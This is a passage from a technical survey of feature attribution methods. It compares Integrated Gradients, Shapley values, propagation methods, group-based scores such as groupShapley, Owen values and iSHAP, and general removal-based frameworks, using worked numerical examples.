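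In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) derive the same components from axioms and call them synergy functions. They also prove that a gradient method is fully determined by how it splits each product of powers, such as x1²x2, if it meets two conditions. The method must be linear in the model, and its scores for longer and longer Taylor approximations must approach its scores for the model itself.

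### How each method weights a term

Let n_i be the exponent of feature i in a term and n the sum of all the exponents. In x1²x2, n_1 = 2, n_2 = 1 and n = 3. At a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input, each factor (x_j − b_j) shrinks to t times its size. Differentiating the term with respect to x_i brings down the exponent n_i, and multiplying by (x_i − b_i) restores the missing factor. The result is

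n_i · t^(n−1) · (the term's value at the input).

Gradient×Input evaluates n_i·t^(n−1) at t = 1, so it counts the term n_i times. Integrated Gradients averages the same expression over t from 0 to 1. The average of t^(n−1) is 1/n, so feature i gets a share of n_i/n. These shares add up to 1 across features, so the Integrated Gradients scores add up to F(x) − F(b).

The table applies the weights to F = x1²x2 with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). Setting either feature to 0 makes the output 0, so both main effects are zero and the interaction accounts for the entire output of 1.

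| Method | Multiple of each term that feature i gets | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 1 if i is the only feature in the term, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 divided by the number of features in the term | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | n_i/n | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gradient×Input | n_i | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Occlusion already credits each feature with the whole interaction, but Gradient×Input gives x1 twice that amount. Gradient×Input therefore lies outside the range from pure to full effects, and its scores sum to three times the output.

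Deng and colleagues describe Gradient×Input differently, as giving each feature only its first-order term. Their proof expands the model around the input instead of the baseline. Around the baseline (0,0), the first-order terms of x1²x2 are zero, while Gradient×Input gives 2 and 1. Their formula for this method therefore uses different terms from their other results, which expand the model around the baseline.

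If no exponent is above 1, the model is multilinear and these differences disappear. Gradient×Input then equals occlusion, and Integrated Gradients equals the baseline Shapley value. For the running example F = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 at (1,1,1), Gradient×Input gives 3, 3 and 2, which are the full effects. Integrated Gradients gives 1.83, 1.83 and 1.33, which are the partial effects. Integrated Gradients also has the same cancellations as the Shapley value, so it gives feature 1 zero in F = x1x2 − x1x3.

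Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many random baselines. If the baselines come from the data, the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. For a multilinear model, these scores are the marginal Shapley values, because averaging over baselines turns baseline removal into marginal removal. For other models, the exponents change how each interaction is split among its features, as they do for Integrated Gradients.

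### Should the exponents matter?

The models x1x2, x1²x2 and x1x2² give the same prediction at (1,1) for every combination of kept and removed features. They have the same explanation game and the same Möbius coefficients, so every removal-based method explains them identically. Integrated Gradients attributes 1/2 of the output to x1 in the first model, 2/3 in the second and 1/3 in the third, and the rest to x2. The exponents affect the component f_12 as a function over all inputs, but not its value at (1,1).

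Lundstrom and Razaviyayn see this as an advantage of gradient methods. Their example is the function x1¹⁰⁰x2 at (2,2) with a baseline of zero. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the output, which they consider unsophisticated, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the output to x1.

The exponent rule looks less convincing at other inputs. At (1,1) the same model outputs 1, and at (1,2) it outputs 2. Only x2 has changed, yet Integrated Gradients credits x1 with about 99% of the increase. Its split also depends on how we encode the features. If we store u = x1² instead of x1, the model x1²x2 becomes ux2, and the split changes from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 and 1/2. The Shapley value and occlusion stay the same, because they only use predictions at the input and baseline values. This dependence on encoding seems a real drawback for pixels, because their brightness scale is partly a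 matter of convention.

Deng and colleagues suggest another reason why the Shapley value may suit images better, which is that Integrated Gradients favours bright pixels. Their theorem supports this only indirectly. A pixel's share of a term depends on its exponent, not its brightness, but brightness makes terms with high exponents larger relative to the others.

### Integrated Hessians

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) extends Integrated Gradients to pairs of features. Its method, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients to its own output. The first application gives feature j a share n_j/n of a term, and the second gives feature i a share n_i/n of that result. The pair's shares from both orders add up to 2n_i n_j/n², and feature i keeps n_i²/n² as its main effect.

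For x1²x2 at (1,1), Integrated Hessians assigns 4/9 to the pair, 4/9 to x1 and 1/9 to x2, so more than half of a pure interaction appears as main effects. Even for x1x2, it assigns only 1/2 to the pair. A main effect under Integrated Hessians is therefore not enough to conclude that the feature has any effect on its own.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a correction that assigns each main effect to its feature and each pairwise component to its pair, and uses the original weights only for terms with three or more features. The correction assigns all of x1²x2 to the pair (x1, x2).

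### Passing scores back through the layers

Propagation methods start with the network's output and pass it back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. A typical unit computes σ(z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and σ is a fixed non-linear function. The methods differ in how they divide a unit's score among its inputs:

- **DeepLIFT**, in its Rescale version, divides the score in proportion to how much each input changes z from its baseline value.
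- **DeepSHAP** uses the inputs' Shapley values for that unit.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)** has several rules. LRP-ε divides the score in proportion to each input's part of z, with a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. LRP-αβ handles positive and negative parts separately.

Deng and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, DeepLIFT Rescale weights Taylor terms by n_i/n, as Integrated Gradients does. The two methods agree because σ depends on the inputs only through their sum. If input i accounts for a quarter of the change in z, both methods give it a quarter of the change in σ(z). DeepSHAP likewise gives equal shares within a layer.

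These results do not carry over to a whole network. Consider

F = ((x1 + x2)² + x2)²,

with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). The first layer computes (x1 + x2)² = 4 and passes on x2 = 1. The second layer adds them and squares the sum, which gives 25. DeepLIFT divides the 25 in the ratio 4 to 1, so the first hidden unit gets 20 and the second gets 5. The 20 then splits equally between x1 and x2, and the 5 goes to x2.

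| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT Rescale, layer by layer | 10 | 15 |
| Integrated Gradients of the whole network | 10.67 | 14.33 |
| DeepSHAP, layer by layer | 10 | 15 |
| Shapley value of the whole network | 11 | 14 |

DeepLIFT matches Integrated Gradients in each of the two layers, and DeepSHAP matches the Shapley value in each, but neither match holds for the network as a whole. Both methods fix each hidden unit's score before dividing it among the inputs, which loses information about how the inputs act through several units at once. We should therefore treat DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as approximations to Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, respectively.

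LRP-ε is an exception because its result holds for complete networks. In a ReLU network with a negligible ε, each active unit outputs exactly z, so dividing its score in proportion to the parts of z multiplies by the same weights as the chain rule. Inactive units pass back nothing. The final scores therefore equal those of Gradient×Input.

If the network also has no added constants, Gradient×Input agrees with Integrated Gradients for a baseline of zero. This is because scaling the input up or down scales the output by the same factor, so the slopes are the same all along the line from zero to the input. Such a network usually has a kink at zero and therefore no Taylor series there, so the n_i and n_i/n weights do not apply to it. How much the two methods disagree therefore depends on the network as well as on their formulas.

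The αβ rule fits the decomposition worst. Its special case, Deep Taylor, gives scores only to inputs with positive parts. For a unit that only adds parts of 3 and −1, the main effects are 3 and −1, but Deep Taylor gives 2 to the first input and 0 to the second. The first input's score absorbs the negative effect of the second, so the map hides the evidence against the class. Deng and colleagues show that the rule also credits inputs with interactions they are not part of. RevealCancel, a second version of DeepLIFT, separates positive and negative inputs without this problem. It treats the two groups as two players and divides interactions between them equally.

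### Does Grad-CAM fit?

Grad-CAM scores locations in the feature maps of a convolutional layer, which are grids showing where the network detects certain patterns. It averages the gradient over each map to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps at every location and sets negative totals to zero. Enlarging the result to the size of the image gives a blurry heat map.

Grad-CAM's last step, which sets negative totals to zero, prevents the method from being a weighted sum of components. Suppose one model gives a location a total of 2 and another gives it −3. Grad-CAM shows 2 and 0 for these models, but for their sum, where the total is −1, it shows 0 rather than 2. Deng and colleagues therefore analyse Grad-CAM without this step. Fanale (2026) does the same in *GRALIS* and describes this version as a first-order Taylor approximation in the feature maps.

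Grad-CAM as people normally use it doesn't fit the decomposition, but a simplified version does for some networks. The fit is exact if the class score is a weighted sum of the averages of the feature maps. Each location's score is then its joint effect across the maps, with zero activation as the baseline. In other networks, averaging the gradients adds an approximation. Even the simplified version assigns contributions to feature maps rather than pixels, and each location in a map can depend on a large area of the image.

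### Experiments on digits and photographs

Deng and colleagues tested their formulas for seven methods on models trained to recognise handwritten digits. They computed only the first- and second-order Taylor terms, combined them using the weights given by the theorems, and compared the results with the methods' actual scores. For second-order polynomial models, the errors were zero except for 0.12% for Integrated Gradients and 0.16% for Expected Gradients, which came from numerical integration. For a small network with smooth activation functions, the nonzero errors ranged from 0.82% for Integrated Gradients to 2.69% for PredDiff. Gradient×Input necessarily had no error, because its reformulated score is the method's own formula.

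The baseline in this test was the input with random noise added. A second-order expansion usually works well over short distances, so the small errors are little evidence that it is accurate for explanations that start from a distant baseline, such as a black image. The researchers also left out the propagation methods, because their formulas for those methods mainly describe single layers.

They then rated fourteen methods on three principles. A method should cover almost all the Taylor terms, give each term only to the features in it, and distribute each term exactly once. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, DeepSHAP and both versions of DeepLIFT meet all three. Occlusion and PredDiff fail the last principle, as any full effect must when features interact. This is a reason not to add up their scores, but it doesn't make the scores themselves wrong.

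Methods that met all three principles were usually better at predicting how the output changed when the researchers removed square patches from digit images. The researchers also checked whether the highest-scoring pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. On this test, the same methods were only slightly better on average. Deng and colleagues caution that this test measures agreement with human intuition, and a network may rely on the background.

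## Explaining with disjoint groups of features

Single pixels rarely mean much to a person, and neither do the fifty columns a bank might derive from one customer's account history. Users then often want a short list of scores that add up to the prediction, one for each group of features, with every feature in exactly one group.

The scheme of Fumagalli and colleagues gives a joint effect for any set S, but it has no rule for dividing the features into groups, and the groups' joint effects need not add up. An example is a model whose only component is a four-way interaction of size 1, with the groups {1,2} and {3,4}.

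| Score | {1,2} | {3,4} | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure joint effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial joint effect (Shapley) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Full joint effect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley value with the groups as players | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The partial joint effect of {1,2} treats that group as one player and features 3 and 4 as separate players, so the group gets a third of the interaction. The partial joint effect of {3,4} treats features 1 and 2 as separate players, so that group also gets a third. Each share is correct in its own three-player game, but because the shares come from different games, a third of the interaction goes to neither group. The last row uses a single game with the two groups as players.

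### Making the groups the players

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) proposed the method in the last row. The method fixes a partition of the features into groups and applies the Shapley formula to a game in which a group can only join as a whole. The value of a set of groups is v(S), where S is the set of all features in those groups.

The decomposition shows what each group receives. v(S) is the sum of the Möbius coefficients m(L) for all sets L inside S, and L is inside S only if every group with a feature in L has joined. In the new game, m(L) is therefore part of an interaction among exactly those groups, and the Shapley value splits it equally among them. If g(L) is the number of groups that have a feature in L, then

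score of group G = Σ m(L)/g(L), summing over all sets L with at least one feature in G.

In the running example, F = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 at (1,1,1), all five coefficients are 1. With the groups {1,2} and {3}, the first group gets two main effects, the interaction between features 1 and 2, and half of the three-way interaction, for a total of 3.5. Feature 3 gets its main effect and the other half of the three-way interaction, for a total of 1.5. The scores add up to the prediction of 5.

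Grouping the features outside G changes only the partial effect, which is the Shapley score. The pure joint effect of G depends only on v(G) and v(∅), and the full joint effect depends only on v(D) and v(−G). If we split {1,2} into two groups, the Shapley score of feature 3 falls from 1.5 to 1.33, because three players now share the three-way interaction instead of two. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly et al., 2026), a guide to game-theoretic scores, warns against comparing scores from different partitions for this reason. It also notes that a group can score highly either because its members interact or because several of them matter individually.

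The computation requires 2^K values of v for K groups, instead of 2^d for d features. With 50 features in five groups, that is 32 values instead of about 10^15. Any of the removal rules can be used, although Jullum and colleagues use conditional removal.

They suggest grouping features either by meaning or by statistical dependence. In a car insurance example, they explained a random forest's predicted probability of a claim by grouping 23 features into personal information, track record and car information. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three claims in five years, personal information lowered the probability, while the track record and, to a lesser extent, the car raised it. The method also suits a categorical feature that the model receives as several 0/1 columns, because it gives the feature one score instead of one per column.

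### Adding up feature scores instead

A simpler way to score a group is to add up its features' ordinary Shapley values. In the running example, this gives 3.67 for {1,2} and 1.33 for {3}. Each score differs by 1/6 from the one computed with groups as the players, because {1,2} then gets half of the three-way interaction instead of two thirds.

Adding up feature scores gives group G a fraction of m(L) equal to the fraction of L's features that are in G. The two methods therefore treat an interaction identically if all its features are in one group, or if it includes the same number of features from each group involved. Every pairwise interaction meets one of these conditions, since a pair that crosses two groups has one feature from each.

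Jullum and colleagues prove that adding up feature scores within each group gives the same result as groupShapley if the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one group, and the groups are independent. Under marginal removal, the first condition is enough, because no component then crosses groups. Conditional removal also requires the second, because correlation alone can then create interactions. For example, let F = x1 + x2 + x3 at (1,1,1), where the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Under conditional removal, v is 2 for any one feature, 8/3 for any two and 3 for all three. Adding up feature scores gives 2 for the group {1,2} and 1 for {3}, while groupShapley gives 1.83 and 1.17.

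These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and simulations by Jullum and colleagues confirm this for one type of model. They used ten normally distributed features in three or five groups. For linear models with products of features from different groups, the two methods agreed when the features were independent and differed more as the correlation grew. For a model with curved pairwise interactions across groups, they reported a large difference even with independent features. The formula above rules this out, because no term involves more than two features. The difference probably comes from estimation error, since each conditional average used only 1,000 random samples.

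Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, show that pairwise terms cancel in the same way for importance scores. They propose measuring higher-order interactions between groups by the difference between a group's score and the sum of its features' scores. A large difference indicates such interactions, but a difference of zero does not rule them out. For example, the four-way interaction at the start of this section produces no difference because it takes two features from each group.

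Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer adding up feature scores, which takes longer and does not give Shapley values for the groups. Its one advantage is that a feature's score doesn't depend on the grouping, so people who group the features differently can use the same scores. But larger groups get larger shares of an interaction. If nine features from one sensor interact with one feature from another, the first sensor gets 9/10 of the interaction. Equal shares seem more sensible for deciding whether to keep each sensor.

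### Dividing a group's score among its features

The Owen value, introduced by the game theorist Guillermo Owen in 1977, also scores individual features, but its definition depends on the groups. A feature's Owen value is its average contribution when features are added one at a time, over all orders that keep the members of each group together.

A feature i in group G collects m(L) only if it is the last member of L to arrive. For that, G must come last among the g(L) groups involved, and i must come last among the members of L in G. The feature's share of m(L) is therefore

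1/g(L) × 1/(number of features that L has in G).

| Running example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Total for {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.33 | 3.67 |
| Owen value with {1,2} and {3} | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The Owen values in a group always add up to its groupShapley score. Computing them requires more values of v than computing the group scores alone, but far fewer than computing ordinary Shapley values. For 20 features in five groups of four, we need 1,152 values of v, compared with about a million for ordinary Shapley values.

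Naudot and colleagues list symmetry as the only one of four standard axioms that the Owen value violates. For example, the three features play identical roles in F = x1x2x3 at (1,1,1), with removed features set to 0. But if features 1 and 2 are grouped, the Owen value gives them 1/4 each and gives feature 3 1/2. Two features in the same group still get equal scores if they contribute equally.

Naudot and colleagues illustrate the choice between a group score and the Owen value with a small classifier for fraudulent transactions. A location mismatch, a foreign IP address and the use of a VPN are all signs of a suspicious login, so they form one group. Someone who only wants to know how much the login evidence counted can use the group's score, while someone who also wants to know which signal within the group mattered can use the Owen value.

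### Finding groups with iSHAP

So far the analyst has supplied the groups. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, search for them instead, separately for each prediction. Their method, iSHAP, looks for the partition that minimizes

(F(x) − Σ v(G))² + λ · Σ |G|(|G| − 1)/2, summing over the groups G,

where v(∅) is 0 after subtracting the average prediction. The first part is the error from treating the groups as if they did not interact. In Möbius coefficients, it is the square of the sum of all interactions that cross groups. The second part counts the pairs of features that share a group and charges λ for each, since otherwise the best partition would always put every feature in one group.

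| Partition in the running example | Σ v(G) | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 4 | 1 | λ |
| {1,3}, {2} or {2,3}, {1} | 3 | 4 | λ |
| {1,2,3} | 5 | 0 | 3λ |

The partition {1,2}, {3} is optimal if λ is between 0.5 and 3. Below that range, all the features form one group, and above it, each feature has its own group. The user has to set λ with the scale of the output in mind, because multiplying the model's output by 10 multiplies every squared error by 100.

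Ten features have 115,975 possible partitions, and Xu and colleagues prove that finding the best one is NP-hard. iSHAP narrows the search as follows:

1. For each pair of features, sample sets of other features, compute the pair's interaction on top of each set, and use a t-test to check whether the average differs from zero.
2. Draw a graph that links every pair with a significant interaction. Features may share a group only if a path connects them.
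3. Try every partition that this rule allows, or start with single features and repeatedly merge the two groups whose merger improves the objective most.
4. Score the chosen groups with the Shapley value, using the groups as players.

In the running example, the last step changes the scores from the 3 and 1 used in the search to the reported 3.5 and 1.5, which add up to the prediction.

Both the test and the objective can miss interactions that cancel. In the earlier model that outputs 1 if at least two of three binary features are 1, each pair's interactions of +1 and −1 average to zero, so the test finds no links and iSHAP reports three separate features. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can wrongly rule out a pair. The objective misses the interactions in F = x1x2 − x1x3 at (1,1,1) because they cancel in the total. Keeping the features separate gives zero error, so iSHAP does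 so for any positive λ. The features then score 0, 1/2 and −1/2, entirely from interactions that the groups do not show.

The grouping also depends on how features are removed. For F = x1 + x2 at (1,1), where the prediction is 2, a correlation of 0.5 gives v(1) = v(2) = 1.5 under conditional removal. Treated separately, the features sum to 3, a squared error of 1, so iSHAP groups them if λ is below 1, even though the model only adds them. Under marginal removal, iSHAP keeps them separate.

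Xu and colleagues tested iSHAP on random models made of functions of disjoint groups of features. It recovered the groups more accurately than a baseline that picked the largest k-Shapley values, and the greedy search did almost as well as the exact search. These models suit iSHAP because no feature takes part in two separate interactions.

A second test used models trained on seven real datasets. The researchers built new inputs by taking each feature from one of two data rows at random, then predicted the model's output from the explanations of the two rows. On a credit dataset, iSHAP explained about 90% of the variation in the output, while SHAP, LIME and k-Shapley values explained 60–70%. The exact search handled up to 32 features within an hour, and the greedy search handled hundreds.

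In their medical example, a random forest correctly predicted that a 55-year-old COVID-19 patient with diabetes and hypertension would survive. SHAP gave hypertension a positive score of 7 percentage points, which is odd for a known risk factor. iSHAP put age, diabetes and hypertension in one group and gave it 28.8 points, 18.6 of them from interaction. Xu and colleagues explain that the two conditions lower the predicted survival of a 55-year-old less than that of the older patients who dominate the data. The group's score is consistent with this explanation but cannot establish it, because a single number doesn't show which of the three features interact or how.

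### Connected components of an interaction graph

If we know a model's interactions, we can choose groups of features that no interaction crosses. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* by Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) does this for neural additive models, which are sums of small neural networks that each receive only a few features. They link two features whenever one of these networks uses both. Features connected by a path of links form a group, so every network belongs to exactly one group. The model can then be written as a constant plus one function for each group, without changing any prediction.

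Such groups remove most of the ambiguity in this section. Under marginal removal, no component crosses groups, so each group's pure, partial and full joint effects are identical. Summing this effect over all groups gives the prediction minus the constant.

Refaeli and colleagues use the groups for a different type of explanation: the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, however the other features vary within a given range. They prove that even when interactions are limited to a small fixed size, finding this set can be as hard as it is for unrestricted neural networks. With disjoint groups, however, an algorithm can compute how far each group could push the score towards another class, then choose the smallest sufficient set by integer programming. On nine tabular datasets, the resulting sets were smaller on average than those from two methods that drop features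 one at a time. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they contained 31% of the features, compared with 66% and 55% for the other two methods.

The method depends on small groups, because the number of cases to check doubles with every feature added to a group. The researchers mostly kept groups small by training models with few interactions. When they instead detected interactions in ordinary networks trained on two medical datasets, the largest groups had three or four features, out of 8 in one dataset and 13 in the other. The additive models built from those interactions were about three percentage points less accurate than the networks. On bike rental data, allowing interactions of up to four features improved accuracy slightly, but the algorithm then finished within an hour for only 32% of the test cases.

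### Image regions as groups

An image has too many pixels for either approach, but neighbouring pixels form natural groups, and those groups form larger ones. The Owen value extends to such a hierarchy. If a region splits into two halves, the score of one half is the average of its contributions with and without the other half, and the same rule applies to every further split.

The SHAP software repeatedly cuts the image into rectangles, which ignore what the picture shows. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build the hierarchy from the image itself. Starting from single pixels, they repeatedly merge the two neighbouring regions for which the following quantity is smallest:

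(squared colour range) × (area) × √(perimeter), all measured on the merged region.

The result is a tree with the whole image at the top. The method scores regions from the top down, always splitting the one with the largest score, until it reaches the limit on model calls. Pixels in an unsplit region share its score equally. Exploring a balanced tree to depth d takes on the order of 4^d calls, so it helps if a few splits isolate the relevant object.

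Rashid and colleagues compared ShapBPT with other methods in seven experiments, including photographs, faces and defects in hazelnuts. ShapBPT had the best average results, and it did better than most other methods even with only 100 model calls. One measure, how well the highlighted pixels matched an outline of the object, favours ShapBPT because its regions tend to follow visible edges. This measure also would not reveal that a network recognises boats by the water around them. The tests that added or removed pixels in order of their scores are better evidence, since they depend on the model's output. In a study with 20 people, participants ranked ShapBPT first in 51% of cases, Grad-CAM in 33%, LIME in 10% and the rectangles in 6%. They judged how much the maps helped them understand the prediction, which does not establish that the maps were right.

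Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that the hierarchy must also be consistent across its levels, and that rectangles and standard clusters of similar pixels do not meet this requirement. They find coarse regions by edge detection and form finer ones by merging pixels, with weights that take attribution into account. They report that their method gives more accurate scores and runs faster than seven versions of SHAP.

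One of Zhou and colleagues' arguments for the Owen value does not hold. They claim that the dummy axiom wrongly gives zero to every pixel in a region if each pixel is redundant given its neighbours, but the axiom applies only to a pixel that adds nothing to any set of pixels, including sets without its neighbours. If the region as a whole changes the output, adding its pixels one at a time must change the output at some step, so they cannot all be dummies.

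They are right that the choice of regions affects the result. Suppose three pixels in a row have a single three-way interaction of size 1. If the first split separates pixel 3 from the others, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it separates pixel 1 instead, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the score of pixel 1 doubles although the model is the same. An analyst can check for this by repeating the explanation with another hierarchy.

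### Group importance for the whole model

Group scores can also describe a model's general behaviour. If features in different groups don't interact, the model is a constant plus one function for each group, and the variance of that function measures the group's importance. A group's importance can differ greatly from the total importance of its features. For F = x1 + x2 + x3, where each feature has variance 1 and x1 and x2 have a correlation of −0.9, x1 and x2 score 1 each but their group scores only 0.2, because they mostly offset each other. With a correlation of 0.9, the group scores 3.8.

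Permutation importance extends to groups in a similar way. Au and colleagues shuffle all the features in a group together, which preserves relationships within the group but breaks those with other groups, and record how much the loss increases. This increase measures a full joint effect, although it averages losses, as ordinary permutation importance does. They also measure a counterpart of the pure effect by comparing the loss when all features are shuffled with the loss when only the group keeps its true values.

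Disjoint groups can still carry the same information. In a simulation, Au and colleagues created three groups of ten features. Group 2 was almost an exact copy of group 1, and group 3 was nearly unrelated to both. The outcome depended twice as strongly on the signal behind group 1 as on the signal behind group 3. They fitted a support vector machine, a standard non-linear model.

| Group | Shuffle only this group | Shuffle everything else | Retrain without this group | Retrain with only this group |
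|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.64 | 6.04 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| 2 (near copy) | 2.57 | 5.90 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

Shuffling shows that the fitted model relies on both copies, but retraining shows that a new model could do without either one. The researchers also added groups one at a time, retraining each time, to find out which groups are worth collecting together. In 100 repetitions, the procedure started with group 1 or group 2 about equally often and always added group 3 next. It then added the remaining copy in only 15 repetitions.

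Some authors divide a group's importance by its number of features so that large groups do not dominate. Au and colleagues show how this can mislead. In their example, three features affect the outcome equally, two in a group of six and one in a group of two. The group of six is about twice as important, but dividing by size ranks the group of two higher. Dividing by size measures the average importance of a group's features, which is rarely what someone choosing between groups wants to know.

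Correlation within groups also complicates comparisons between them. When three groups affected the outcome through the same formula, a random forest's permutation scores for the group with the weakest internal correlation were on average less than half of those for the group with the strongest. Au and colleagues regard the groups as equally important and note that the forest split more often on the highly correlated features. But part of the gap may reflect a real difference in importance, because correlation also changes how much a sum of features varies.

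### When interactions overlap

A partition works badly when a feature interacts with several others that do not all interact with one another. For example, the prediction of F = x1x2 + x2x3 + x3x4 at (1,1,1,1) is 3. With removed features set to 0, the decomposition has three non-zero components, one for each product.

Grouping by connected components puts all four features in one group with a score of 3, which is correct but explains nothing. Under iSHAP's objective, {1,2} and {3,4} is a better grouping if λ is between 0.25 and 3. Each group then scores 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from the interaction between features 2 and 3. A reader would reasonably conclude from these groups that features 2 and 3 do not interact. Listing the three interacting pairs would be exact and would take only one more score than the two groups. Xu and colleagues leave explanations with several interactions per feature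 to future work.

In such cases it is better to list the largest interactions, as SPEX does, unless the user needs groups for a practical reason, such as deciding which sensors to keep. If the groups are fixed, the analyst should at least report how strongly they interact. For two groups G and H that together contain all the features, the interaction is v(D) − v(G) − v(H) + v(∅), which is 1 in the example. groupShapley already computes these four values, so calculating the interaction requires no further model calls. With more groups, the values groupShapley computes also give every interaction among them.

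Another option is to split the data instead of the features. Let F = x1x2 + x2x3, where x2 is either −1 or 1. Any partition that no interaction crosses must put all three features together. But if we split the data by the value of x2, the model is x1 + x3 in one region and −(x1 + x3) in the other, so features 1 and 3 can have separate scores. GRANITE, the regional method described earlier, searches for such splits, and Herbinger and colleagues extend it to groups of features. A group's pure and full joint effects differ only by interactions that cross its boundary, so the splits need to remove only those interactions. Herbinger and colleagues leave open how to choose the groups, and a poor choice would require more regions.

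## How far the unification reaches

The scheme of Fumagalli and colleagues has three removal rules and three ways of counting interactions, so it does not cover methods that retrain the model or weight the interactions differently. Gevaert and Saeys developed a more general theory that allows any removal rule and any set of weights.

### Three choices and two theorems

In this theory, a removal-based method consists of three choices:

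1. A removal rule, which gives a reduced prediction F_S for every subset S. The rule only has to ensure that F_S ignores the removed features and that F_D is the model itself.
2. A behaviour Φ to explain, such as the output at one input, the loss or the variance of the output.
3. A set of fixed weights a(S,T), which give the score of S as Σ a(S,T) · Φ(F_T), summing over all subsets T.

Single-feature occlusion and LOCO, which retrains the model without one feature, both assign a weight of +1 to the complete feature set and −1 to the set without feature i. They differ only in the first two choices.

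Gevaert and Saeys prove that every additive decomposition comes from some removal rule, which we can find by defining F_S as the sum of the components inside S. The theory therefore covers Hooker's generalized decomposition. It also covers the textbook decomposition that hid the reader's number of shoes in a main effect, so being covered by the theory doesn't guarantee that a decomposition is good.

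A second theorem shows that every removal-based score is a weighted sum of the values of a cooperative game, plus a constant in some cases. The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, which requires a weighted sum. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) had already pointed out that a set function underlies every removal-based explanation. The constant appears when, for example, a method scores feature i by F_i without subtracting F_∅, so a feature with no influence still scores F_∅. The constant is zero for any method that gives zero to every set containing a feature whose removal never changes Φ.

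Because the weights can be chosen freely, the framework also covers scores other than pure, partial and full effects. The Banzhaf value, from the study of voting power, averages a feature's contribution over all subsets of the other features, with equal weight for each subset. In the running example F = x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 at (1,1,1), it gives 1.75, 1.75 and 1.25. These scores sum to 4.75 instead of 5, so the Banzhaf value violates efficiency. But if we merge two features into one player, that player's score is the sum of their separate scores. Features 1 and 2 get a total of 3.5 either way, whereas their Shapley values gave 3.5 when merged and 3.67 when added separately.

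### Minimal and idempotent decompositions

Since any decomposition qualifies, Gevaert and Saeys define properties that separate the useful ones:

- A **minimal** decomposition has no avoidable interactions. If we can write F without any term that joins a given group of features, the components for that group and all larger sets containing it are zero.
- An **independence-preserving** decomposition gives a zero component to every set that contains a feature the model ignores.
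- An **idempotent** decomposition leaves its own components intact. Decomposing f_S again returns f_S and nothing else.

Most removal rules are linear, meaning that the reduced prediction for a sum of two models is the sum of their reduced predictions. For linear rules, the first two properties are equivalent. The third holds exactly when removing features in several steps gives the same result as removing them all at once.

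| Decomposition | Minimal | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | yes | yes |
| Marginal | yes | only if features are independent |
| Conditional | only if features are independent | only if features are independent |
| Hooker's, where it is unique | yes | yes |
| The whole model as one interaction | no | yes |

The second row extends the result of Kuo and colleagues, which covered only rules that remove features one at a time. Marginal removal averages over correlated features jointly, so the earlier result did not cover it. Marginal removal is still minimal, because removing a feature that the model does not use as well cannot change the average.

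Marginal removal fails the third property for F = x1x2 when the features have mean zero, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The interaction it produces is x1x2 + 0.5. Applying marginal removal to that interaction gives a constant of 1, two main effects of −0.5 each and the same interaction, so by the method's own standard the interaction still contains lower-order effects.

The last row of the table shows that idempotence alone does not make an interaction pure. Gevaert and Saeys consider a precise definition of purity an open problem, although hierarchical orthogonality is a strong candidate when features are correlated.

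### Axioms about the model

Because the usual axioms of the Shapley value concern the game, Gevaert and Saeys restate them as functional axioms, which concern the model:

- **Null:** a set that contains an unused feature scores zero.
- **Dummy:** a feature that enters the model only through its own additive term has no interactions, and its score depends only on its own value.
- **Symmetry:** two features that the model treats alike get equal scores when their values are equal.
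- **Anonymity:** relabelling the features changes only the labels of the scores.

Single-feature occlusion satisfies the null axiom because setting an unused feature to its baseline cannot change the prediction. Conditional Shapley values violate it, as the earlier examples with F = x1 showed.

A method can satisfy one axiom and violate another. Baseline Shapley values satisfy the null axiom but violate symmetry when the baseline values differ. For F = x1 + x2 at (2,2) with the baseline (0,1), the Shapley values of x1 and x2 are 2 and 1.

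The theory lets us check such guarantees once for many methods. If a method gives zero to players that never contribute, and its decomposition is independence-preserving, it satisfies the functional null axiom. Shapley–Taylor scores therefore satisfy it under marginal removal but not under conditional removal. Gevaert and Saeys present the axioms as descriptions of behaviour, not requirements. A measure of a group's joint effect, for example, should violate the null axiom, because a group with one unused member can still matter.

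### Three frameworks and the status of LIME

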